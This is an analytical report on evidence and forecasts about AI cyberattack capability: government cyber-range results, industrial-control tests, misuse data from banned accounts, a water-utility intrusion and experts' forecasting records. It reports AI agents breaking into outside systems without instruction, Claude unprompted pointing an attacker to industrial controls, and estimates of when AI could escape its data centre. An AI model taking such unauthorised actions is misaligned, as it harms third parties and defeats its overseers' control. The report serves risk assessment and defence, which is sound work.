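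AISI reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to show how much the model had improved. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and 26% to 88% for six in ten.

The newer version was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower. The April version got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that come before the industrial ones, so its skill with industrial equipment was not tested. The newer version finished the 7-step range half as often as the 32-step one, which suggests the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty.

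Neither range had defenders, and AISI did not penalise models for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once given network access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, so it planned harder ranges.

### Zero Energy

AISI published the results for the Zero Energy range on 1 December 2026. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, which has separate corporate, management and research sections. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, and the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic. AISI gave the models a goal, a starting machine and no login credentials. The NCSC reviewed the range's design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

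GPT-6.2 Astra reached the objective in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate under these conditions is probably above 78%.

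Both models always succeeded, so further progress on this range has to be measured by something other than success rate, such as time or cost. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra cut the time by 64% and the cost by 61%, to 15.4 hours and $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, Engadget reports. These costs are based on public token prices and exclude staff time, and the public can't buy the version that AISI tested.

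Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a comparable real network. AISI tested the models with their hacking safeguards switched off. No person or AI system responded to the intrusion, so the models did not need to avoid detection. Zorz adds that the software lacked patches issued since September 2026, and that AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because the feature didn't work well on the simulated machines. The models also only had to recover one password hash, which is a narrower objective than stealing research or disrupting a business.

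The most serious flaw was the misconfigured router, which in effect let the models start inside the network, though still without credentials. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once they get into a network, but not of whether they can get in. AISI plans to have the next version test models starting both outside and inside the network.

Other conditions may have made the range harder to attack than a typical company's network. It had no employees to deceive and no neglected old systems, and the models had no internet access. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The range was also unusually small and used no cloud services, which could make an attack easier or harder.

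Haigh thinks the newest models can probably break into some British organisations on their own, and expects defenders could detect such attacks if they reacted in time. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence if "some" means organisations with weaker defences or nobody watching the network.

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real products as well as simulated networks. Its FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges using current software and hardware, again with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the hardest "Elite" challenges. Irregular sorts the challenges by predicted difficulty, but GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" ones and only 30% of the "Medium" ones, so the difficulty predictions are not very reliable. The results support AISI's finding of a large improvement between the two models, although GPT-6 Astra still failed most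 of the challenges.

### How thin is the evidence on industrial systems?

Zero Energy might resemble a utility's office network, but despite its name, it does not simulate a power or water system. It has no pumps, turbines or industrial controllers. An attack on a plant could begin in an office network, but the attacker would still have to get into the control system, and might also have to overcome safety equipment that shuts the plant down.

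Cooling Tower includes a control system, but the published successes are three runs by one model on an undefended range. An earlier experiment used a more realistic plant. In the summer of 2025, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States used Claude Sonnet 4 to reproduce attacks on a detailed model of a water treatment plant, with the aim of helping defenders test their systems faster. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* gives the laboratory's estimate that reproducing the attacks took three hours instead of several weeks. The researchers had built some of the attack tools for the model in advance, so the experiment shows that AI can save experts time but not that it can replace them.

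Security companies have reported more dramatic results. Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, let leading models attack an isolated copy of a factory network with hundreds of devices, including real controllers and a robotic arm. The models achieved all eight objectives the company set, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In one run, a model was acting inside the control zone just over 16 minutes after breaching the outer defences. In another test, a model took control of the arm, paused for a person to approve the movement, and then moved it.

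Working controllers make this test more realistic than a written exercise. But the models could achieve every objective and still have a low success rate if many attempts failed along the way. Security products slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, and one controller at first rejected a command to stop. The testbed imitated a factory, so the results may not apply to a power station, where the equipment and the consequences are different.

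The security company Frenos studied planning rather than execution. In its October 2026 study, it gave ten models information about an industrial target, the access already available, the possible actions and the goal. The models had to use this information to plan a sequence of steps, and a simulation checked whether the sequence would work. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports 16,980 tests: 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at complete plans and 576 simulated runs.

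The 90% in the headline applies to three of the ten models, which scored 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5%. Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* reports that the other three frontier models scored 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9%, and that the average for all six was 57%. A model could score badly because it planned poorly or because it declined to help, and only poor planning would reassure a defender. Frenos didn't name the models, so other researchers can't easily repeat the tests or work out why the scores differ so much.

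Frenos acknowledged that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have. It also said the study did not show that AI can find targets or carry out attacks without human direction. The results are evidence that some models can reason about industrial attacks when someone supplies the facts. Collecting those facts may be the hardest part of attacking a real plant, and the study left it out. Frenos has a commercial interest in customers taking the threat seriously, so its figures need independent confirmation before anyone uses them in a forecast.

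Other facilities could provide such evidence, including the cyber range at NLR, a US national laboratory for energy research. The range combines data from computer networks and physical equipment, and NLR studies how attackers could use AI to plan and carry out attacks. It would be most useful for forecasters to know how often named models succeed in attacking a realistic utility with working safety systems and human defenders.

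### What can a novice do with an AI agent?

The ranges measure models working alone, but RAND has also studied how much AI helps people. In its first study, novices and more technical users, some with a background in security, had eight hours to attempt capture-the-flag challenges with chatbots from August 2025. RAND found no statistically significant uplift from the chatbots, and the participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

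In April 2026, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands and write programs, running on Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only when a process got stuck.

This is a large change in eight months, and most of it may come from replacing the chatbot with an agent. A chatbot user has to understand the advice, type the commands and interpret the errors, but with an agent that work no longer depends on the user's skill. Forecasters who extrapolated from the first study alone would have missed the change, because that study only measured people using a chatbot.

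The two studies measure slightly different things, however. The first observed recruited participants, while in the second the researchers operated the agent themselves with simple instructions. A real novice might fail to install the software or to notice that it had stalled. RAND also saw one model build on another model's progress, which saved time and money. Attackers might be able to do the same on a system that was only partly cleaned up after an earlier break-in. In a test, though, leftover progress can make a model look faster than it is.

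RAND thinks it's reasonable to assume that unskilled people will soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they can't already. Its results support this for systems like those in the exercises, but they don't show that a novice could stay hidden in a utility's network or know what to do after reaching the controls.

### Tests with active defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had an AI agent attack several networks, first with no defender and then while a second AI agent secured the machines, watched for intrusions and responded. The attacker captured between 41% and 100% of the targets without a defender, depending on the scenario, but its success fell to between 0% and 55% with one.

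The size of the effect depended on the scenario and the defender. On test networks of 6 and 30 machines, the best defensive arrangement reduced the attacker's success from 100% to zero. In a military intelligence exercise, the attacker took over all 16 machines without a defender, but none with one. In a company network of 13 machines, the defender cut the number of compromised machines by 45% and made the attacker three times slower, but didn't stop it.

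A smaller defending model, alias2-mini, did worse than Claude Opus 4.6 in that company network. It detected the attacker ten times faster, but the attacker still took over 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender. The small model failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out. A test that measures only detection can therefore make a network look safer than it is.

These results don't justify simply lowering AISI's figures. Runs on the two test networks were limited to 60 minutes, so a defender could win by delaying the attacker, while GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took over five hours. In the most centralised arrangement, the defender could also change any machine on the network at will. Many utilities couldn't allow that, because an automatic change to a controller might interrupt the service it was meant to protect. The researchers came from the security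 company Alias Robotics and a firm that supplies cyber ranges, so both companies had an interest in the outcome. AISI has said it will add active defences to its own ranges, which would provide a more independent test.

### What banned accounts reveal

AI companies can see some real attempts at attacks, which adds to the evidence from laboratory tests of what attackers could do. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and gave it a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combines the user's intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential damage.

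Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About 69% sought help developing tools such as malicious software, while only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move between machines inside a network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The AISI ranges mainly test the later stage of attacks, after the intruder is inside a network, so until March 2026 typical misuse was much less advanced than what the best models could do in a laboratory.

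The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues partly attribute this to attackers asking for more help with live operations, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The risk score also includes the model's ability to help, so more capable models could raise it even if attackers' requests stayed the same.

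Anthropic selected these 832 accounts from a larger number of banned ones because it had enough detail about them, so the total doesn't measure how many attackers there are or whether their number is growing. The data also exclude people who escaped detection, used another company's model or ran an open-weight model on their own computers. If safeguards drive the most careful attackers to open-weight models, the remaining accounts could look less dangerous while the overall threat grows.

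Counting the techniques an attacker uses isn't enough to judge the risk. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign that had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The attackers, whom it calls GTG-1002, used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, but received the maximum risk score of 100. They differed from those accounts in that Claude carried out long parts of the operation itself, while people chose the direction and handled the final theft of data.

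### The attempt on a Mexican water utility

In January 2026 an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, as part of a wider campaign against Mexican government organisations. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, gives the most detailed account. Dragos examined more than 350 files that another firm, Gambit Security, had recovered from the campaign.

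In an intrusion at a water utility, Claude did most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen information. While exploring the office network, Claude identified a system connected to the utility's industrial equipment and recommended it as a target. The attacker hadn't asked it to look for industrial systems and showed no meaningful knowledge of them. Attempts to break into that system failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the control systems.

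The case shows that AI can point an ordinary data thief towards a water system's controls, but not that it can defeat industrial defences. Dragos observed no new industrial attack capability and judged that AI had mainly saved time, by cutting days or weeks of tool-building to hours. Dragos sells protection against such attacks, so it is more credible when it says it has not seen AI disrupt infrastructure on its own.

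WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), an alert from the water industry's information-sharing body, appeared a day after Dragos published its findings on the case. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary of press coverage, appeared the same day as the alert. Anyone counting incidents should treat all of these as a single case, for which the evidence comes largely from one investigation.

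### Which incidents did AI cause?

The term "AI-enabled attack" covers everything from a program acting against its developer's wishes to a criminal polishing an email. For forecasting, the most useful test is whether the incident would have happened in much the same way without AI. The answer is often uncertain, but the known cases vary a good deal:

| Incident | Role of AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
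| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's models attacked without instructions to do so | Access to a production database |
| Breaches during tests of Claude, disclosed in 2026 | Four versions of Claude broke into outside systems | Unauthorised access to other organisations' systems |
| GTG-1002, reported November 2025 | Claude ran long parts of the operation under human direction | Compromised government and infrastructure targets, stolen data |
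| Monterrey water utility, January 2026 | Claude did most of the technical work under human direction | Breached office network; control systems not reached |
| Water utilities in at least seven US states, 2026 | None publicly known | Loss of water pressure, flooding |
| Gas-turbine plant in the UK, 2026 | None publicly known | Four days offline |

AI clearly caused the first two incidents. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* describes both as cases in which AI agents hacked outside systems on their own. The NCSC responded to such incidents by warning that detecting them afterwards would not be enough and calling for real-time oversight. Counts of attackers will miss these cases because no human attacker was involved.

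GTG-1002 and the Monterrey break-in belong in the middle. People decided to carry out both attacks, and skilled people might have succeeded without AI, but probably more slowly or with a larger team. The November 2026 attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions can't yet be placed, because AI's role in it is still unclear.

The attackers in the last two rows caused physical disruption, and no one has publicly linked AI to it. Other attacks on infrastructure have succeeded with very simple methods. Since at least March 2026, a group that US agencies have tracked and believe is linked to Iran has attacked industrial controllers in government facilities, water systems and the energy sector. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) notes that the group's method requires no exploit. If a controller can be attacked without an exploit,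 a model that is better at finding zero-days adds little to the danger.

Among known attacks, the ones with the clearest evidence of AI use are not the ones that caused physical damage. This is mildly reassuring, but the records are poor. Investigators learned about AI's role in Monterrey because someone recovered the attacker's files, which rarely happens. An attacker who used AI to study a plant beforehand might leave no trace of that in the plant's logs.

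It can be hard to tell whether AI helped an attacker. By October 2025, another Iran-linked group, CyberAv3ngers, had used GPT models to study industrial controllers and had also disrupted industrial systems, according to Help Net Security's *The energy sector is ground zero for global cyber activity* (2025). This doesn't establish that the models contributed to the disruption.

The same article describes a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology study of six threat databases. The researchers found few explicit reports of AI-related attacks on the energy sector, and thought underreporting might be the reason. The AI system they used to sort the records recognised 77% of the energy-related cases in their test. A count made this way would miss almost a quarter of the energy incidents in the databases, as well as any that went unreported.

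### How far behind are open-weight models?

When an open-weight model gains an ability, attackers can use it without an account that a company could ban. The lag is the time between the release of a closed model with a given test score and the release of the first open-weight model to match it:

lag = release date of open-weight model − release date of closed model

AISI's tests imply that GLM-5.2 lags four months behind Claude Opus 4.6, and Epoch AI's comparison gave a lag of four to seven months. If the time horizon for hacking doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, the leading closed model can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long with a four-month lag (2^(4/4.7)) and about 2.8 times as long with a seven-month lag.

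The lag depends on which skill evaluators measure. In July 2026, NIST released a joint assessment of the open-weight model Kimi K3 by AISI and CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI. They used ExploitBench, a benchmark for building exploits. A model could catch up on that benchmark and still be far behind at finding vulnerabilities or running a long operation. In the Frenos study, the best open-weight model produced workable plans in 36.2% of attempts, and the best American open-weight model did so in 5.2%. Frenos didn't identify the models, so nobody can convert that gap into months.

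Haigh estimated that in 2027 open-weight models will become able to do what the Astra models did on Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so the measured lag of four to seven months would put the date between January and April 2027. It could be later, because the lag was measured on narrow tasks and Epoch AI doubted that it would hold for the strongest models. An operator deciding when to replace an old system should probably still plan for early 2027.

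### Indicators for infrastructure operators

Operators of power stations and waterworks can follow this evidence without testing any models themselves. Laboratory results usually give the earliest warning, while investigations of real attacks are more relevant but arrive later. Dragos, for example, published its findings on Monterrey about four months after the break-in. Testing can also be interrupted for political reasons. The US government blocked testing bodies in other countries from examining some leading American models, and AISI resumed this work only in October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The British government is considering rules for reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, which could fill some of the gaps described below.

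| Indicator | What it measures | Who publishes it | How often | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber range results | Whether a model can complete a whole attack on a simulated network | AISI | As it tests new models; April, May and December in 2026 | Security teams, real plants, models it can't access |
| Tests on real products | Whether a model can break current software and hardware | Irregular | With some model releases | Whole networks, and how each operator sets up its equipment |
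| Assessments of open-weight models | Hacking skills that anyone can obtain | AISI and CAISI, through NIST | No fixed schedule | Industrial skills, later modifications of the model |
| Industrial attack tests by security companies | Planning against, or control of, simulated plants | Frenos, Booz Allen | Single studies so far | Independent checks; Frenos also withholds model names |
| Banned accounts | How attackers use one company's models | Guru and colleagues at Anthropic, with some results in Verizon's annual breach report | One analysis, covering a year | Undetected users, other companies' models, open-weight models |
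| Investigations of break-ins | What attackers did and how far they got | Dragos | Case by case, often months later | Attacks that leave no record of AI use |
| Alerts for the water industry | New threats to water utilities | WaterISAC | As threats emerge | Other industries; often depends on someone else's investigation |
| AI incident database | Press reports of harm or near-harm involving AI | OECD | As reports appear | Unreported attacks, and whether AI made the difference |
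| Government warnings about controllers | Active campaigns against industrial equipment | The US agency CISA and its partners | As campaigns emerge | Whether the attackers used AI |

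## How well do experts predict a specific dangerous capability?

AI models have tended to pass particular tests earlier than experts expected. It is harder to say whether experts overestimate the resulting harm, because serious harms are rare and many forecasts run to 2028 or beyond. Only a handful of forecasts have known results so far, and several depend on the same few models.

### How a panel produces a forecast

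Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting specialists' judgements about something that nobody can yet measure. The organisers first need a proxy, an event they can observe in place of the one they care about. For example, they might use whether a model outscores a team of virologists on an exam, because nobody can directly check whether AI has made biological weapons easier to build. Experts may still disagree about what the result implies about the danger.

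Each member of the panel then writes down an estimate privately, since people who hear someone else's number first tend to stay close to it. Afterwards they compare estimates and reasons, and may revise their own. Discussion can correct a misreading of the question or spread a fact that only one person knew, but it can also produce agreement without accuracy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the range of forecasts of biological risk narrowed notably after people saw the results of a laboratory trial and one another's predictions. Nobody knows yet whether the narrower range is more accurate.

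The organisers also have to combine the answers, and for rare events the choice of method can nearly double the headline figure. Suppose five people put the chance of a disaster at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The median is 10%, but the ordinary average is about 19% because the 60% answer pulls it up. Converting each probability into odds, taking the geometric mean and converting back gives about 12%.

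Once the outcome is known, the organisers can score each forecast. A common measure is the Brier score:

S = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if nothing happens and 0.81 if the event occurs. The measure rewards honesty. If someone believes the chance is q but reports p, they should expect a score of

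q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p equals q. One score says little about a forecaster's skill, however, because a good forecaster who says 10% will still look foolish one time in ten.

### Forecasts of test results

Google DeepMind made an early attempt to forecast dangerous abilities through test scores. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues tested Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, hacking, self-proliferation (roughly, acquiring resources and continuing to run without human help), and reasoning about themselves. They found no strong dangerous abilities. They also commissioned professional forecasters to estimate when later models would get high scores, and their median estimates ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the ability.

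Someone would have to run the same tests on newer models to settle those forecasts properly. Other results give an indirect answer for the InterCode-CTF exercises, which were part of the hacking set. People need at most about 41 minutes for each exercise, and by February 2026 the best models in the Lyptus study had a 50% horizon of about three hours. For these exercises, a date near the start of the forecasters' range would therefore have been about right, and a date near the end much too late. Checking the forecasts for persuasion and self-proliferation would require separate results.

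In biology, a clearer miss came from a study by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and how that risk would change if language models reached certain abilities. The study's question appears in the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the median expert's answers as 0.3% at baseline and 1.5% under several hypothetical abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

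The participants generally didn't expect a model to match such a team until 2030 or later. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, before the institute published the study. The experts' knowledge of virology provided limited help because the question was about how fast AI would progress. Someone who knows how hard a problem is for a trained person may assume it is equally hard for a model.

The result meant that part of what the experts had treated as hypothetical was now true, so by their own answers the relevant risk was closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%. That conclusion depends on how well the virology test reflects real laboratory work, and other evidence is mixed. Leading models have outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions from the experts' own specialities. But on ProtocolQA, another test of laboratory troubleshooting, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% against 54% for experts.

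### A forecast of what novices can do in a laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation, ran a randomised trial in the summer of 2025 to test how language models affect novices' laboratory work. The 153 participants attempted tasks similar to those needed to build a virus. Some could use language models, and the others had only the internet. In August, Active Site contacted the Forecasting Research Institute, which collected predictions of the result.

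Active Site reported that 5.2% of the people with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. That is about four people against five, too few to show much about the complete sequence. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the estimated success rate with models was about 1.4 times the rate without them, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The trial therefore gives no clear evidence that the models helped, though it doesn't rule out that they doubled the success rate.

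Superforecasters predicted the result more accurately than experts in biosecurity and virology. After seeing it, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The small revision is reasonable because an outbreak also depends on people's intentions, on materials and on many steps the trial left out. The forecasters thought even a fivefold uplift in a future trial would correspond to only a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak.

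The trial's results will also go out of date quickly. RAND found no significant uplift from August 2025 chatbots on hacking challenges, but eight months later an agent solved the same challenges by itself. Such a jump is less likely in a physical laboratory, where a model still needs a person to do the work, but newer models could give better instructions than those from mid-2025.

### AI 2027's hacking forecast

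The scenario *AI 2027* came with a detailed forecast of hacking ability. In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) forecast performance on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag problems from four professional-level contests. The forecast is for the best model inside the leading American company, allowing up to ten attempts per problem and no more spending than the equivalent human work would cost.

Dean also forecast a "hacking horizon", the length of task at which AI succeeds half the time, measured by how long a top professional team of five would need. Multiplying by five gives the human work involved:

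| Date | Cybench score | Hacking horizon | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 (estimate) | 40% | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| December 2025 | 80% | 50 minutes | About 4 hours |
| December 2026 | 100% | 5 hours | 25 hours |
| April 2027 | | 24 hours | 120 hours |
| August 2027 | | 400 hours | 2,000 hours |
| December 2027 | | 200,000 hours | 1 million hours |

The Cybench forecast for 2025 was close. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the problems within ten attempts. The best unreleased model in December may have done better, but Dean made the forecast in April, when it implied that the score would double within a year. The forecast of 100% by the end of 2026 may have been slightly late, since Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly every problem. However, that model had 30 attempts at each problem, three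 times as many as Dean allowed.

Dean's horizon is harder to check. He based it on the fastest team's time in each contest, which ranged from two minutes to 25 hours. Contest problems are clearly specified and always have a solution, which may not be true of real targets. Dean therefore assumed that a team would need to try about five approaches on a real task for every one that worked. Under that assumption, a model that solved even the 25-hour problems would have a horizon of only five hours.

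Interpolating between Dean's values for December 2025 and December 2026 gives about 67 minutes of work by five professionals for February 2026, or 5.6 hours of human work in total. The nearest measurement is from Lyptus Research, which found 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. The larger budget fits Dean's rule on spending better, because two million tokens cost about $5 at the token prices of the Zero Energy runs, while five professionals working for an hour would cost hundreds of dollars.

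On that comparison, the forecast was too low. But the Lyptus tasks came from benchmarks, and applying Dean's fivefold discount for real targets reduces 10.5 hours to 2.1, which would make the forecast too high. Determining which is right requires a measurement on real targets.

The early success is also weak evidence for the later rows. For dates up to 2026, Dean extended a benchmark trend with a standard S-shaped curve. For later dates, he assumed that hacking ability would follow the speed-up of AI research, which reaches 1,000 times by December 2027 in the scenario. Between August and December 2027, the horizon grows 500-fold, doubling about every two weeks. Someone could fully accept the Cybench forecast and still think this growth very unlikely.

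Some of the forecasts rest on small polls. At a security workshop in November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal an American company's model before 2030. This result can't be read as a probability, because someone who thinks the chance is 55% and someone who thinks it is 95% can both agree.

In a separate session in January 2025, ten participants estimated the hacking horizon an AI system would need to take control of its own server in a strongly protected data centre. Their combined estimate was about 271 days. Dean used such estimates to forecast when AI systems could escape human control, then lowered the probabilities to allow for stronger security. Nobody can score the 271-day estimate until a system succeeds or fails under comparable conditions. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't test the estimate, because the models there attacked another company's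 systems.

### Forecasts that models overtook in 2026

AISI expected that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range, but a model did so the first time the range was used. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, as Engadget reports. AISI kept revising its forecasts upwards during the year, but progress still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report.

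AISI also acknowledged in May that its results did not show "when AI will reach specific capability thresholds", according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). By then, two new models had exceeded even its revised trend for hacking ability.

Part of the forecasting error on Zero Energy may come from a flaw in the range rather than a misjudgement of the models. AISI's staff made their prediction about the network they meant to build, but the one they built had a misconfigured router. Diario TI notes that AISI's own review had missed the misconfiguration. The next version corrects it and should show how much it helped the models. The misconfiguration probably doesn't explain the whole surprise, because the models still had to find a route through defences in which the NCSC's reviewers had found none.

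The prediction's wording could also have caused a dispute. Diario TI describes it as covering public models, while Engadget describes it as covering any model released in 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out in September and solved the range, so the prediction failed on an ordinary reading of either version. A strict reader could object that AISI tested the model with its safeguards switched off, a version the public did not have.

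A larger problem is that AISI didn't publish a probability. If "no" meant a 95% chance that the range would hold, the Brier score is about 0.90, which is very poor. If it meant 60%, the score is 0.36, which is ordinary for a wrong forecast. Evaluators who build a new test could easily write down a probability before they run it, and after a few years they would have a useful record of their accuracy.

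The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel did give a number, 3.4 hours for METR's 80% horizon at the end of 2026, although this concerns software tasks more than hacking. One model had reached 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May. At a doubling time of 4.2 months, closing the remaining gap takes

4.2 × log₂(3.4 / 3.1) ≈ 0.56 months

or about 17 days. By the end of December, the same trend would give a horizon of around 11 hours, more than three times the forecast. METR has since rebuilt its series with longer tasks, so the institute will have to decide which version settles the question. The forecast will very probably turn out too low on either.

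### How to read an intelligence assessment

Intelligence agencies forecast in words. British analysts use a scale called the probability yardstick, which gives each phrase a fixed range:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
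| Almost certain | 95% or more |

The gaps between the ranges discourage readers from treating the phrases as exact. Readers without the scale can easily misread the phrases. "Realistic possibility," for instance, means nearly even odds but may sound like a remote risk.

The NCSC has made several such forecasts about AI and hacking:

| Judgement | Phrase | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes critical systems more vulnerable within two or three years of May 2025 | Realistic possibility | A measure of vulnerability with a baseline from 2025 |
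| Attackers use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure by 2028 | Likely | A minimum number of organisations and sectors, with evidence that AI was involved |
| AI-powered malware features in a ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely | One confirmed attack, and a definition of "AI-powered" |
| Russia and China use AI more routinely in hacking by 2028 | Highly likely | A count of operations now and in 2028, which only intelligence agencies could make |

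The May 2025 judgement comes from Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, in City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure*. The judgement on old technology appears in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, a summary of a speech by the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne. The last two come from the NCSC's annual report of 3 November 2026.

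The ransomware forecast is the easiest of these to test, but its terms are ambiguous. "AI-powered" could mean that the malicious program calls a model while it runs, or just that someone wrote it with a model's help. The looser meaning would make the forecast almost trivial, because about 69% of the banned accounts that Anthropic analysed had sought help with building attack tools, and infrastructure covers many sectors. Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* lists energy, transport, defence, food, healthcare and finance. To confirm the forecast under the stricter meaning, investigators would have to recover the program and show that it called a model while running.

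The deadline matters just as much. "By 2028" could end on 1 January 2028, about 14 months after the report, or at the end of that year, about 26 months after it. Suppose the probability is 85% over 26 months and the risk stays constant throughout. The chance of an attack in the first 14 months is then

1 − 0.15^(14/26) ≈ 0.64

or 64%, which the yardstick calls "likely" and not "highly likely".

Even if the ransomware forecast clearly resolved yes, the attack might have done little damage. A failed attempt to lock a hospital's billing records could count if the malware was AI-powered. Eastern Eye describes how hackers manipulated refrigeration controls in French supermarkets in October 2026, heating some units above 50°C and forcing shops to throw away food. A similar attack in Britain would disrupt the food supply, but it wouldn't count unless the attackers also demanded payment and used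 AI-powered malware.

Press reports can omit a forecast's probability. Eastern Eye reports that Russia and China are "highly likely" to use AI more routinely, while Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* says they will routinely use it. If they don't, a reader of the second article might count that as an error by the NCSC, even though "highly likely" allowed for it.

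Agencies also publish these forecasts to change what people do. At the report's launch, Horne criticised organisations for relying on "tech on the cheap" and argued that AI exposes weaknesses they have tolerated for too long. If operators respond by replacing their old systems, the attack may never happen, and the forecast will look wrong because people acted on it. Agencies also get more blame for failing to warn of an attack than for a false alarm, which gives them a reason to choose the stronger phrase.

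In its earlier assessment, which covered the period up to 2027, the NCSC wrote that "Technical surprise is likely." The Zero Energy result fits that description, but so would many other events. The statement is therefore weak evidence of the agency's foresight, though it is a good reason to prepare for the unexpected. Peter Haigh's estimate that open-weight models will match the Astra models' performance on Zero Energy in 2027 is much easier to check, provided AISI keeps the original range. If AISI tests open-weight models only on the corrected version, a failure could mean either that they are weaker than the Astra models or that the corrected range is harder than the original.

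### How the record compares with forecasts of general AI

The table lists the forecasts whose outcomes are known or nearly known. It includes two from forecasting platforms and one about AI progress in general.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biorisk study, virology test | 2030 or later | April 2025 | Years too late |
| Metaculus, AI gains unauthorised access | Median July 2028 | July 2026, if the Hugging Face break-in counts | Two years too late |
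| AISI, Zero Energy | Not by a model released in 2026 | Solved by a model released in September 2026 | Too late |
| Expert panel, METR's 80% horizon | 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 | Very probably too low |
| Dean, Cybench | 80% in December 2025 | 76.5% in September 2025 | Close |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, disruptive state attack using AI | 4% by July 2026 | No such attack | Unclear from one case |
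| *AI 2027*, progress during 2025 | The scenario's pace | About 65% of that pace | Too fast |

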